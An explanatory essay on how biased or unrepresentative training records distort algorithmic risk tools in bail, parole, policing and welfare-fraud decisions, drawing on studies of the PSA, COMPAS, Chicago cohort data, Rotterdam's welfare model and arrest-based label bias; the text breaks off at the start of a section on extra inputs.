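# "Bias in, bias out": how biased training data affects algorithmic legal decisions, and whether the bias can be found and corrected

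## What legal prediction tools learn from

Courts, police forces, parole boards and benefit offices use algorithms to estimate whether people will miss a court date, commit another offence or claim money they have no right to. Developers build most of these algorithms from records of past cases. They look for facts that went together with an outcome and turn those facts into a formula that scores new people. If police, judges or caseworkers treated one group worse in the past, the records can reflect that treatment and the formula can repeat it. The slogan "bias in, bias out", the title of a 2019 article by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, refers to this problem. Past discrimination can also make a tool more lenient towards the group that suffered it, and even perfectly accurate records can produce scores that people call biased. Which of these happens depends on the details of how developers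 built the tool.

### From past cases to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because much about its construction is public. It is a risk assessment tool, a formula or model that scores how likely a person is to face rearrest, miss court or commit an offence. American judges see its scores when deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records in nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. Past cases like these, from which an algorithm learns its rule, are called training data.

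Each past case needs a label, which is the recorded outcome the algorithm learns to predict. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists three for the PSA: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Each case also needs inputs, the recorded facts the algorithm uses to make its prediction. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the PSA's developers tried hundreds of inputs from interviews and court files, including drug use, employment, family situation and prior convictions, and kept nine.

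The next step is to fit a model. In principle this means trying many versions of a rule on the training data and keeping the one whose predictions come closest to the labels. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, report that the PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and a probability $p$ of the outcome, the model has the form

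$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

and the fitting procedure picks the weights $b$. Raising an input $x_i$ by one unit multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{b_i}$, a number that statisticians call the odds ratio. The PSA's developers apparently rounded the odds ratios to whole numbers to make scoring easier. An input with an odds ratio of 2.1, say, would count for two points.

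Most tools in use are about this simple. The company that sells COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool, publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Researchers used theory and earlier studies to specify the form of the rule for the LSI-R, which probation services use worldwide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working example of more advanced machine learning in this field, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. The problems with training data can therefore affect a nine-item checklist as well as sophisticated AI.

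These tools produce a score, often a probability or a number of points that represents one. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a score of 70% is accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even if a particular defendant never does. The scores are informative but not especially precise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that compared randomly chosen people who went on to have the predicted outcome with randomly chosen people who did not. The chance that a tool had given the higher score to the person with the outcome ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

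Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a person counts as high risk. Lowering it flags more people who would have stayed out of trouble, while raising it misses more people who would not have. The data cannot determine how to balance these errors. APPR's *How the PSA Works* advises each locality to develop its own "release conditions matrix" to guide release decisions, so two counties could treat the same score differently.

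The last step is the official's decision. Judges can usually ignore the score, and they know things that are not among the tool's inputs, such as whether the defendant showed remorse. Things that should not matter, such as a judge's tiredness, also affect their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the PSA's recommendations about 70% of the time in its first randomised field trial.

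### Which decisions

The same basic design turns up in several kinds of legal decision:

- **Bail.** A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions.
- **Sentencing.** A judge weighs the risk of reoffending when choosing a punishment. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends some offenders for diversion from prison.
- **Parole.** A board decides whether to let a prisoner out early. Boards have used risk scores since the 1930s, Mayson notes. Louisiana is unusual in letting a score decide by itself: prisoners whom the state's system does not rate as low risk cannot even be considered for parole, ProPublica found.
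- **Police deployment.** Software combines old and current crime reports to pick the areas that officers should patrol.
- **Benefit-fraud investigation.** An agency scores claimants and investigates those with high scores. In the Netherlands, a scandal over fraud accusations from an automated system brought down the cabinet, as Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls.
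- **Prediction of judgments.** A model learns from past rulings to forecast what a court will decide. Its label is the judge's decision, where a bail tool's label is something the defendant did afterwards.

Prediction is only one of the ways courts and prisons now use AI. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* also lists facial recognition, summaries of court documents and therapy bots on prison tablets.

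### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The slogan adapts an old programmers' joke, "garbage in, garbage out". The earliest printed use cited in Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) is from the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957, in an article about the US Army's new computer specialists. One of them, William Mellin, explained the phrase to the reporter. He did not claim to have invented it, and Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* does not establish who did. The idea dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines, complained that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give right answers if it was given wrong figures.

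Mellin mostly used "garbage" to mean bad programming: "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." By 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase to refer to the quality of the information people put into the computer, and it has kept that meaning.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is an influential statement of the idea in law. It argues that an algorithm is only as good as its data, which may hold the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. The paper is about American employment discrimination law, particularly employers who use data to pick job applicants, but most of the argument also applies to legal prediction tools. Barocas and Selbst gave an example in their 2015 testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If an employer has always turned down graduates of women's colleges, a computer that learns from those hiring decisions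 may learn to turn them down too.

In the 1980s, a British medical school had too many applicants and wrote a program to help sort them, using its own earlier admissions decisions as training data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) recounts in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that the program discriminated against women and applicants with immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the school's selectors had done so.

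This is a very clear case of "bias in, bias out" because the label was the selectors' own decision, which the program was built to imitate. In a bail tool, the label is rearrest or a missed hearing, so a judge's prejudice reaches the training data less directly. For instance, it can affect which defendants go free and so have the chance to miss a hearing. It is not obvious in advance whether this raises or lowers a group's scores.

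Barocas and Selbst also saw limits to the garbage comparison. They told the Commission that some models discriminate because they are not good enough, and others because they are "too good" and pick up real patterns produced by inequality. Their example is a firm that found that employees who lived far from work tended to quit sooner. Nothing was wrong with the data, but the firm dropped distance from its model because where people live in America correlates with race. Mayson focuses mostly on this kind of case, arguing that any prediction from an unequal past will be unequal. Whether an accurate but unequal prediction counts as "biased" depends on the definition.

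### Three meanings of "bias"

People use "bias" to mean at least three things. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, covers "unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance" in a single definition. This fairly reflects common usage, but it combines complaints that need different evidence. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define bias more neutrally as a systematic deviation from some norm, and ask speakers to specify the norm. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* takes the same approach.

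A prediction tool can be called biased because it violates a norm of accuracy, equality between groups, or justice. It violates accuracy if it has a systematic statistical error, meaning that its predictions miss in a consistent direction, for example by overstating the risk of everyone under 25. It violates equality if one group gets higher scores than another, whatever the reason. It violates justice if it helps the state do something to people that the state ought not to do.

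Any one of these can occur alone. For example, a court's tool might overstate everyone's chance of missing a hearing, by the same amount in every group, and the court might use the scores only to decide who gets a text-message reminder. The scores would be wrong, but there would be no gap between groups, and the worst result would be a few unnecessary texts.

Suppose that people from one side of the county really do miss more hearings because the bus to the courthouse is unreliable. An accurate tool will give them higher scores. This gap between groups involves no error, and using the scores to offer lifts doesn't seem unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about COMPAS. More false alarms among Black prisoners than among white prisoners seem unfair to Black prisoners when a high score leads to prison, but not when it leads to helpful services.

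ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. To separate injustice from racial disparity, Narayanan asks whether using the tool would be just if the study had found no disparity. Some legal theorists would say no, because they think jailing people for what they might do fails to respect them as responsible agents. Narayanan does not commit himself to that view, and many people reject it, but neither making the tool more accurate nor equalising the scores would answer the objection.

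The meaning of "error" depends on what the predictions are compared with. Fazelpour and Danks say a model can be statistically biased when its predictions differ from the data already observed. By that standard, a developer who adjusts scores to make up for past discrimination deliberately adds bias. A tool can also match arrest records exactly and still be badly wrong about who commits crimes.

### Where partial records get in

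There are four points at which gaps in the records can distort a tool.

The first source of bias is sample selection, the choice of which people or cases enter the training data. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites researchers who point out that if police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, their records will contain too many people from those neighbourhoods. Having too few people from a group also causes problems. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer with only a handful of excellent older workers, whose backgrounds differ from those of the excellent young ones. A model trained on this employer's data will mostly learn to recognise good young workers.

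The choice of label can also introduce bias. No agency has a list of everyone who committed a crime, so developers use a proxy label, a recorded outcome such as arrest that stands in for the unrecorded one. Mayson says that most risk assessment tools in criminal justice predict arrest, and calls it a poor proxy for crime. The gap between arrests and crimes matters most when it is larger for one group than for another, a problem called label bias. Missed court dates are probably a more reliable label. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use them, since the count depends less on how many officers a district has.

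A defendant who spends the whole period before trial in jail has no outcome on record, because he cannot miss a hearing and nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because they are known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker treated in a certain way. Only about half of the 1.5 million records collected for the PSA were usable. According to APPR, the rest were unusable because the people had been in detention or the data were incomplete. Filling the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same inputs could be wrong, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that was not recorded.

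The inputs are the remaining weak point. Files contain what an official had reason to record, often in very little detail. Louisiana's parole score, called TIGER, weighs past parole violations heavily. One prisoner who corresponded with ProPublica and Verite News had been paroled after a 1994 drug conviction and broke the terms by drinking and staying out past curfew. Three decades later, that violation still counted against him. The score does not account for what prisoners have done since to rehabilitate themselves.

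One set of records can have more than one of these problems. A resident of a heavily policed neighbourhood is likely to have more prior arrests, which raise his score when used as inputs. He is also more likely than someone elsewhere to be arrested again for the same conduct, which makes the high score look correct.

These distortions are hard to measure in any real place because nobody knows the true number of offences to compare the records with. An invented county avoids this problem because its true numbers are known. It has two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, and exactly 300 people in each group reoffend within two years, whether or not the police find out. The two groups therefore have the same base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. If a tool gives one group higher average scores, the difference must come from the records or from how people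 used them.

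## Choosing whose records to train on

Suppose the invented county wants a risk assessment tool. Before fitting a model, the developer has to decide which places, years, groups and sources to draw past cases from. These choices are hard mainly because records of people most like those the tool will score tend to be the scarcest.

A county's own files reflect its own police and courts, but a small county may have only a few hundred usable cases. The PSA's developers pooled data from nearly 300 jurisdictions, which gave them far more cases, but the resulting formula may not fit any one of those places well. Recent cases are the most relevant, but a tool that predicts rearrest within two years cannot be trained on people released last year, because the two years have not yet passed. A developer who wants more cases has to use older ones.

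If the developer samples each group in proportion to its size, the largest group has the most influence on the formula. Taking extra records from a small group gives it more weight, but the sample then no longer mirrors the population. Cases that an agency already has on file cost almost nothing, but somebody had a reason for opening each one, so they aren't a random sample. Published court judgments have a similar drawback, since courts publish only some of them. Investigating people at random avoids this problem, but it takes staff time and many of the checks find nothing.

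### A small group in a shared formula

Suppose half the people in each of the county's groups are out of work. In group A, 15% of people with jobs and 45% of people without jobs reoffend, so being out of work raises the risk by 30 percentage points. In group B the figures are 25% and 35%, a difference of 10 points. Both groups still have the same base rate of 30%.

The county trains a simple model on 900 records from A and 100 from B:

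$$\text{risk} = b_0 + b_1x$$

Here $x$ is 1 for someone out of work and 0 for someone with a job. The model has one slope, $b_1$, for everybody. Because unemployment is equally common in both groups, the fitted slope is the average of the two true effects, weighted by the number of records:

$$b_1 = 0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 10 = 28 \text{ points}$$

That is 2 points too low for A and 18 points too high for B. The scores come out like this:

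| | True risk in A | True risk in B | Score for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 15% | 25% | 16% |
| Out of work | 45% | 35% | 44% |

The average score in B is still correct at 30%, so comparing the groups' average scores would not reveal the error. But if a court treats anyone who scores above 40% as high risk, it will flag all 500 unemployed people in B, whose true risk is below that threshold.

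As long as everyone shares one slope, collecting more records from B only moves the error from one group to the other. With 500 records from each group, the slope is 20 points, which is wrong by 10 for both. With 100 from A and 900 from B, it is 12, which is nearly right for B but 18 points too low for A.

To get rid of the error, the model has to be able to treat the groups differently. Let $g$ be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A:

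$$\text{risk} = b_0 + b_1x + b_2g + b_3xg$$

The term $b_2g$ raises or lowers the scores of everyone in B by the same amount, without changing the slope. The last term gives B its own slope, $b_1 + b_3$, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of records from B. With 100 records, chance alone could easily put the estimate anywhere from about −8 to 28 points. With 900, the range narrows to about 4 to 16.

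Many tools cannot do this openly, because they leave out characteristics such as race and gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research suggesting that leaving out gender can hurt women, since a tool that treats them like men may overestimate their risk of reoffending.

### Records from another time

Crime and policing change, so a formula that is accurate for one generation can be inaccurate for the next. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, measured this effect in 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children. The team trained models on participants born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to participants born in the mid-1990s and compared the predictions with Illinois arrest records.

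The predictions were about right for the older group. For the younger group, a simple model using facts such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty overpredicted the chance of arrest by about 89%. When it predicted a 40% chance, the real chance was about 21%. A model with 35 inputs overpredicted by 56%, and a more flexible machine-learning method also overpredicted.

Montana and colleagues tested less worrying explanations for the result. The error appeared in every racial group they studied, so it was not just racial bias. Leaving out drug arrests, where police have a lot of discretion, made almost no difference. Because real tools rely heavily on criminal history, the team also added whether a person had been arrested at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 onwards. This reduced the error, but the two models still overpredicted by roughly 67% and 35%.

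Part of the cause is that arrests for major types of offence in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the gap between the generations about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing. Scaling every score down would not be enough to correct for this, because the relationship between the inputs and the risk of arrest had also changed. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger group. The weight on any one input depends on which others the model includes, so such details are less reliable than the general pattern.

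The changes also affected who ranked as high risk. The team compared the quarter of younger participants whom the old models ranked as riskiest with the quarter picked out by models trained on the younger group. On average, only 53% of the people in one quarter were also in the other. When the team varied the method and inputs within the older group, the overlap was between 65% and 98%.

This is good evidence that old records can mislead, but it comes from one city and from a sample of the general population. Courts score people who have already been arrested, and the size of the error might be different for them. The error could also change direction, because many of the declines in arrests have since levelled off or reversed, and a tool trained on years with few arrests could underpredict risk when arrests rise.

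Two years earlier, three of the four researchers had warned in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) that tools trained on earlier generations might be poorly calibrated for later ones. Sampson (2026) returned to the finding in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, but he used the same Chicago data, so the essay is not an independent test. He adds that arrests fell most steeply among the most disadvantaged children, particularly poor Black youth. An outdated tool may therefore misjudge this group most, although the 2023 study did not test that directly.

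The simplest remedy is to update tools more often. New York City used a pretrial tool developed in 2003 until 2020 without updating it. Montana and colleagues also suggest reweighting the data so that recent cases have more influence than old ones, though they say the exact method would need testing. They also suggest adding inputs that capture changes in society as a whole. That may be difficult, because the error did not shrink when they added census data on participants' neighbourhoods at several ages. Sampson thinks updating is necessary but insufficient, because the relationship between risk factors and arrest keeps changing. His book *Marked by Time* (2026) extends the argument to other changes, including lead exposure and the growth of community organisations.

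### Records from another place

A tool can become inaccurate in a new county for the same reasons it can become inaccurate over time. Suppose developers build a tool to predict missed court dates in a county that sends no reminders, and a neighbouring county halves every defendant's risk by sending text reminders. If the second county uses the tool, every score will be twice what it should be.

The usual test of accuracy would not detect this. Most validation studies report how often a tool scores a person with the outcome above a person without it, and doubling every score would not change that figure. In the Chicago study, moving the 35-input model from the older group to the younger one lowered the figure only from 73% to 71%, even though the model overpredicted arrests in the younger group by 56%.

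This makes the research on tools in different places hard to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in studies of sentencing tools with more than 500 people, the figure ranged from 57% to 75%. An older analysis of 68 studies in thirteen countries found an average of 66% for general offending. So tools usually retain some ability to rank people by risk. But the range combines different tools, populations and study designs, so a county can't use it to work out how much accuracy it would lose by borrowing a particular tool. Very few of the studies report calibration, which the county would need to know before treating a score of 30% as a 30% risk. In *State v Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required a warning that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on the state's population.

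Moving a tool to another stage of the justice system can also cause problems. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes research on adolescents whose antisocial attitudes and behaviour increased after each arrest or conviction. Some factors that predict reoffending may therefore result partly from earlier contact with the system, so a formula trained on people with long records may not suit someone facing a first charge.

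### Rotterdam's welfare model

In Rotterdam, much of the problem was where the training cases came from. The city pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and cannot check them all every year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, originally built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank recipients by the chance that they were breaking the rules. On average, the city selected about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people for investigation each year.

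Much of what the public knows about the model comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that spent nearly two years requesting documents. The city handed over the model and its code but refused to release the training data, offering charts of each input instead. The journalists then found that the city had accidentally left real records, without names, in the code behind the charts.

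The records covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED. The city had chosen some at random. It had investigated others because of anonymous tips, or because it was checking a whole category of people, such as all the men in one postcode. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, sometimes by honest mistake, compared with about 21% of recipients chosen at random.

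Overstating everyone's risk might not have mattered much, because the city used the scores only to rank people. Choosing whom to investigate in different ways for different groups would matter far more. Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women on welfare are breaking a rule. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 210 violations. It checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, half of which are right, and finds 500. A model trained on these records will score women as more than twice as risky as men. Lighthouse gives a similar hypothetical example, but could not establish whether anything like it had happened, because the city declined to explain how it had selected the people in the data.

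Recipients under 27 made up nearly 7% of the city's welfare population, so a representative sample of this size would have included about 880 of them, but the training data had only 52. Age was nevertheless the most important input by a wide margin, and being young raised a person's score. The model's 500 decision trees could apply different rules to different groups, but 52 people are very few to learn a rule from.

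Lighthouse Reports found that scores fell steadily with age, so the pattern did not rest on the under-27s alone. The Pulitzer Center's story therefore probably goes too far in saying that the model's conclusion about the young came from a sample too small to be useful. The lack of records for under-27s makes their scores unreliable, but it does not show whether those scores were too high.

The journalists tested the model by comparing the scores of real groups in the data, and by changing one characteristic for everybody in copies of the data. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of 1.7. When the journalists made everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents have in common. Language had a bigger effect. People were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch as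 when they gave everyone good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men.

These tests show which groups the model singled out, but not whether it was wrong to do so. Lighthouse did not have the labels, which would have shown whether parents, for example, really broke the rules more often. Even the labels would have been hard to interpret, since past investigators may have investigated some groups more closely than others.

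The model's overall accuracy is also in dispute. Internal documents rated it 50% better than choosing people at random, while one outside expert called it "essentially random guessing". Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's privacy assessment for a planned replacement, reported that checks based on the old model had ended in terminated benefits or repayments more often than random checks had. These accounts could all describe the same performance. If "50% better" means finding 1.5 times as many violations, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 chosen at random. That would save investigators some time, but 68 of every 100 people flagged would still be checked despite having broken no rule.

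In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that the model could produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy as an input. It also found too few safeguards against bias, and the city accepted all six of its recommendations. Rotterdam had already changed the inputs several times. The city's income director said that its own tests had found some groups over-represented among the high scorers, although the city never ran the code written to check for this. Rotterdam stopped using the model later that year.

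The city then began work on a replacement, to be trained only on people it had chosen at random for checks over the previous five years. This was a sensible response to the sampling problem, because random choice keeps old suspicions from affecting who enters the data. Nobody knows whether the people the city never checked had broken a rule, which is a problem for the trade publication Gemeente.nu's suggestion that it should have used data on all recipients. A model trained on a good sample can still predict badly, so Rotterdam was wrong to claim that a model trained on random checks is "by definition" more effective than random selection.

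According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city told councillors in September 2023 that it had paused development of the replacement. Nobody found out how well it would have worked. The city also said the earlier model had only chosen people for routine reviews, not fraud investigations, and denied that it had wrongly branded anyone a fraudster. But Gemeenteraad Rotterdam's *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024), a motion the council adopted that May, states that past algorithms had wrongly selected people as possible fraudsters. Amsterdam, meanwhile, spent years trying to build a fairer model of its own.

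### Checking a sample before using it

The easiest check is to compare the training data with the people whom the tool will score. In Rotterdam, counting the recipients under 27 would have revealed that more than 800 were missing. Comparing the share of violations in the data with the share in the random sample would have shown that the cases were unusual. But a sample can pass the first of these comparisons and still be misleading, as in the example of the neighbours' tips, where the data contain equal numbers of men and women.

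Another check is to compare predictions with outcomes separately for each group. In the invented county, this would show that unemployed people in B score 44%, but only 35% of them reoffend. If the test includes only 50 of these people, chance can easily move the observed rate by 13 points in either direction, which is enough to hide the error. With 450, the margin is about 4 points. A small group may therefore need extra records for testing as well as training. In *Ewert v Canada*, the Supreme Court faulted the prison service for using tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

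The test cases also have to come from a better source than the training data. Developers often set aside part of their records for testing. If Rotterdam had done this with the records in the tips example, half of the women in the test set would also have been rule-breakers, and the model would have looked accurate. Only a test on randomly chosen people would have exposed the mistake.

Finally, a court or agency can run the tool on its own most recent cases before relying on it. It should compare the predicted rates with the actual rates, since a tool can rank people well and still predict twice the actual risk for everyone. If the scores are too high or too low by a similar proportion for everyone, rescaling them may be enough. If the inputs no longer predict the outcome in the same way, as in Chicago, the developer has to fit the model again.

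## Choosing the outcome the tool predicts

Even with a well-chosen sample, a developer still has to choose a proxy label for offending. Mayson reports that most American tools that predict arrest count an arrest for any offence within a set period, and only a few predict arrest for a particular type of crime. Other tools predict reconviction or a return to prison. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, notes that people who return to prison have not always reoffended.

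The choice of outcome affects whether a tool counts as biased. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending.

### How recording changes the scores

A simple identity connects the two:

$$\text{recorded rate} = \text{offending rate} \times \text{chance that police record an offence}$$

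In the invented county, 300 of the 1,000 people in each group reoffend within two years. Suppose police record 60% of the reoffenders in group A and 40% of those in group B. The files will then contain 180 reoffenders from A and 120 from B. A model that predicts these records accurately will give average scores of 18% for A and 12% for B, although the true reoffending rate is 30% in both.

Both scores are too low, but B's is further off. If the court treats anyone above 15% as high risk and everyone has their group's average score, it will flag all of A and none of B. The usual tests will not reveal that the tool is predicting the wrong outcome, because its scores are perfectly calibrated to the records, where 18% of A and 12% of B do end up.

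Leaving group membership out of the model may not help much, since other inputs can carry the same information. If police recorded past offences at those same rates, someone in A who committed ten offences would have about six on file, while someone in B with the same history would have about four.

The identity also leaves out people whom police arrest for crimes they did not commit. If police wrongly arrest 2% of the 700 people in A who commit no crime, that adds 14 people to those arrested and raises A's average score to 19.4%.

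### Why the records cannot explain the gap

A developer who sees 180 arrests in one group and 120 in the other might conclude that police watch A more closely. But many different counties would produce exactly these records:

| | Reoffend in A | Reoffend in B | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal enforcement | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 180 and 120 |
| Unequal offending | 30% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 180 and 120 |
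| Both, in opposite directions | 20% | 30% | 90% | 40% | 180 and 120 |

Each group has one known number and two unknown ones, so the right row cannot be identified from the arrest file alone. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) makes the general point that nobody can detect label bias from the recorded outcomes alone.

Making the groups' scores equal removes an error in the first county but creates one in the second. Mayson argues that people on both sides of the debate tend to assume one explanation for the difference without saying so. If enforcement has distorted the data, she thinks the developer should correct the distortion or find a better label, and should not use the data if neither is possible. If the groups do offend at different rates, changing the data cannot remove the difference without making the predictions worse. She adds that such a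 difference would reflect social and economic conditions, not innate criminality. Her example is high-stakes financial crime, which white men commit disproportionately because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police. They mostly use surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or suffered.

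### Drug and driving offences

The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for offences that police discover by looking for them. Mayson notes that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that police arrested Black people at higher rates than white people for the same activity. Another team used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that police in some neighbourhoods issued more tickets than the amount of speeding could explain.

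Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to work out how much this matters for four real tools: the PSA's scores for new arrests and new violent arrests, a pretrial tool from Virginia, and a British tool that predicts reconviction. They calculated scores for 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest history. Black people scored slightly higher on all four tools, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

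But people with the same number of arrests may not have committed the same number of crimes. The researchers therefore turned the identity around:

$$\text{crimes} = \frac{\text{arrests}}{\text{arrest rate}}$$

They estimated arrest rates for each type of crime from two national surveys, one on drug use and one on crime victims. They used these rates to estimate how many crimes were missing from each group's records, then assigned those crimes to the group's members at random, giving more to people with more arrests. When they compared Black and white people with the same estimated number of crimes, the gaps grew to between 4.5% and 10.7% of the score range. For the PSA's new-arrest score, which runs from 1 to 6, the gap rose from about 0.06 points to 0.36.

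The exact figures depend on a lot of guesswork. Nobody knows who committed the missing crimes, and national arrest rates may not fit one county in Texas. But the gap between Black and white people remained when the team varied its assumptions. The comparison of Hispanic and white people showed no clear increase, but this result is not very informative because the victim survey included too few Hispanic people to estimate their arrest rates.

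The study makes a strong case that comparing people with equal arrest records can hide bias. Even small distortions may matter. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which slight label bias changed how a tool's accuracy compared between racial groups.

### Is arrest for violent crime a fair measure?

Police have less choice about whether to make an arrest for robbery than for drug possession, so many researchers prefer to test tools on arrests for violent crime. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) did this in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, a study of more than 33,000 people under federal supervision after a conviction. They call violent arrest the "most unbiased criterion available" and give three reasons to trust it.

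First, victims' descriptions of their attackers roughly match the arrest figures. In surveys, for example, about 60% of robbery victims said the attacker was Black, similar to the share among people arrested for robbery. Second, surveys in which people report their own offences show similar racial differences, particularly for serious violence. Third, when people's problems change, such as those with drugs or employment, their chance of rearrest changes too, which suggests that arrests track behaviour.

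By this measure the federal tool did fairly well. When it scored two people of the same race, only one of whom was later arrested for violence, that person got the higher score 72% of the time among Black people and 75% of the time among white people. A given score also meant a similar chance of violent arrest in both groups, although the tool modestly overestimated the risk for white people.

Police discretion alone is also hard to square with the study's arrest rates. Police arrested 31% of the Black participants and 24% of the white participants for any offence, compared with 9% and 6% for a violent one. If the racial gap came mainly from police choosing whom to arrest for minor offences, it should be proportionally smaller for violent offences, but it was, if anything, larger.

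Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested the assumption behind this approach more directly. They used nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both either Black or white. The victim or a witness had often described the offender, so the researchers could count how many incidents led to an arrest:

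| Crime | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. A tool trained on these arrests could therefore understate the risk that Black people will commit violence, compared with white people.

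Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. Police in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, made an arrest in 26% of cases, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each of the two areas, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's cases with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white one, which pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

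Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police departments may also record crimes differently. The data cannot show which of these explanations is correct. When the researchers adjusted for details such as weapons, injuries and the victim's race, the remaining link between the offender's race and arrest was mostly small, and its direction depended on which cases they included.

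The figures also leave out unreported crimes. Only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019 were reported to the police. Reporting rates are generally higher when the victim is Black. Since most violent crime happens between people of the same race, this could offset some of the difference in arrest rates. It might also help explain how victim surveys and arrest figures can match nationally even though police arrest Black offenders less often for the crimes they know about.

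On race, the two studies are closer than they first appear, because neither suggests that arrests for violence exaggerate Black people's share of violent crime. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein, in a 2018 analysis that Fogliato and colleagues discuss, also concluded that these arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits violence. Mayson declined to take a side, saying she had neither the data nor the expertise.

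But a measure can be about right for each race on average and badly wrong for particular people. A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would rate an assault-prone person in Nashville as about twice as risky as an identical person in Memphis. It would also rate someone likely to commit rape as safer than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault, because rape leads to arrest much less often. Skeem and Lowenkamp's third reason does not address this problem, since arrests can track behaviour in general even if police catch some offenders far more often than others.

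### When an extra input makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input to a model can do harm when the label is biased. Developers often assume this risk is small, because the model will use the input if it is useful and give it almost no weight if it is not.

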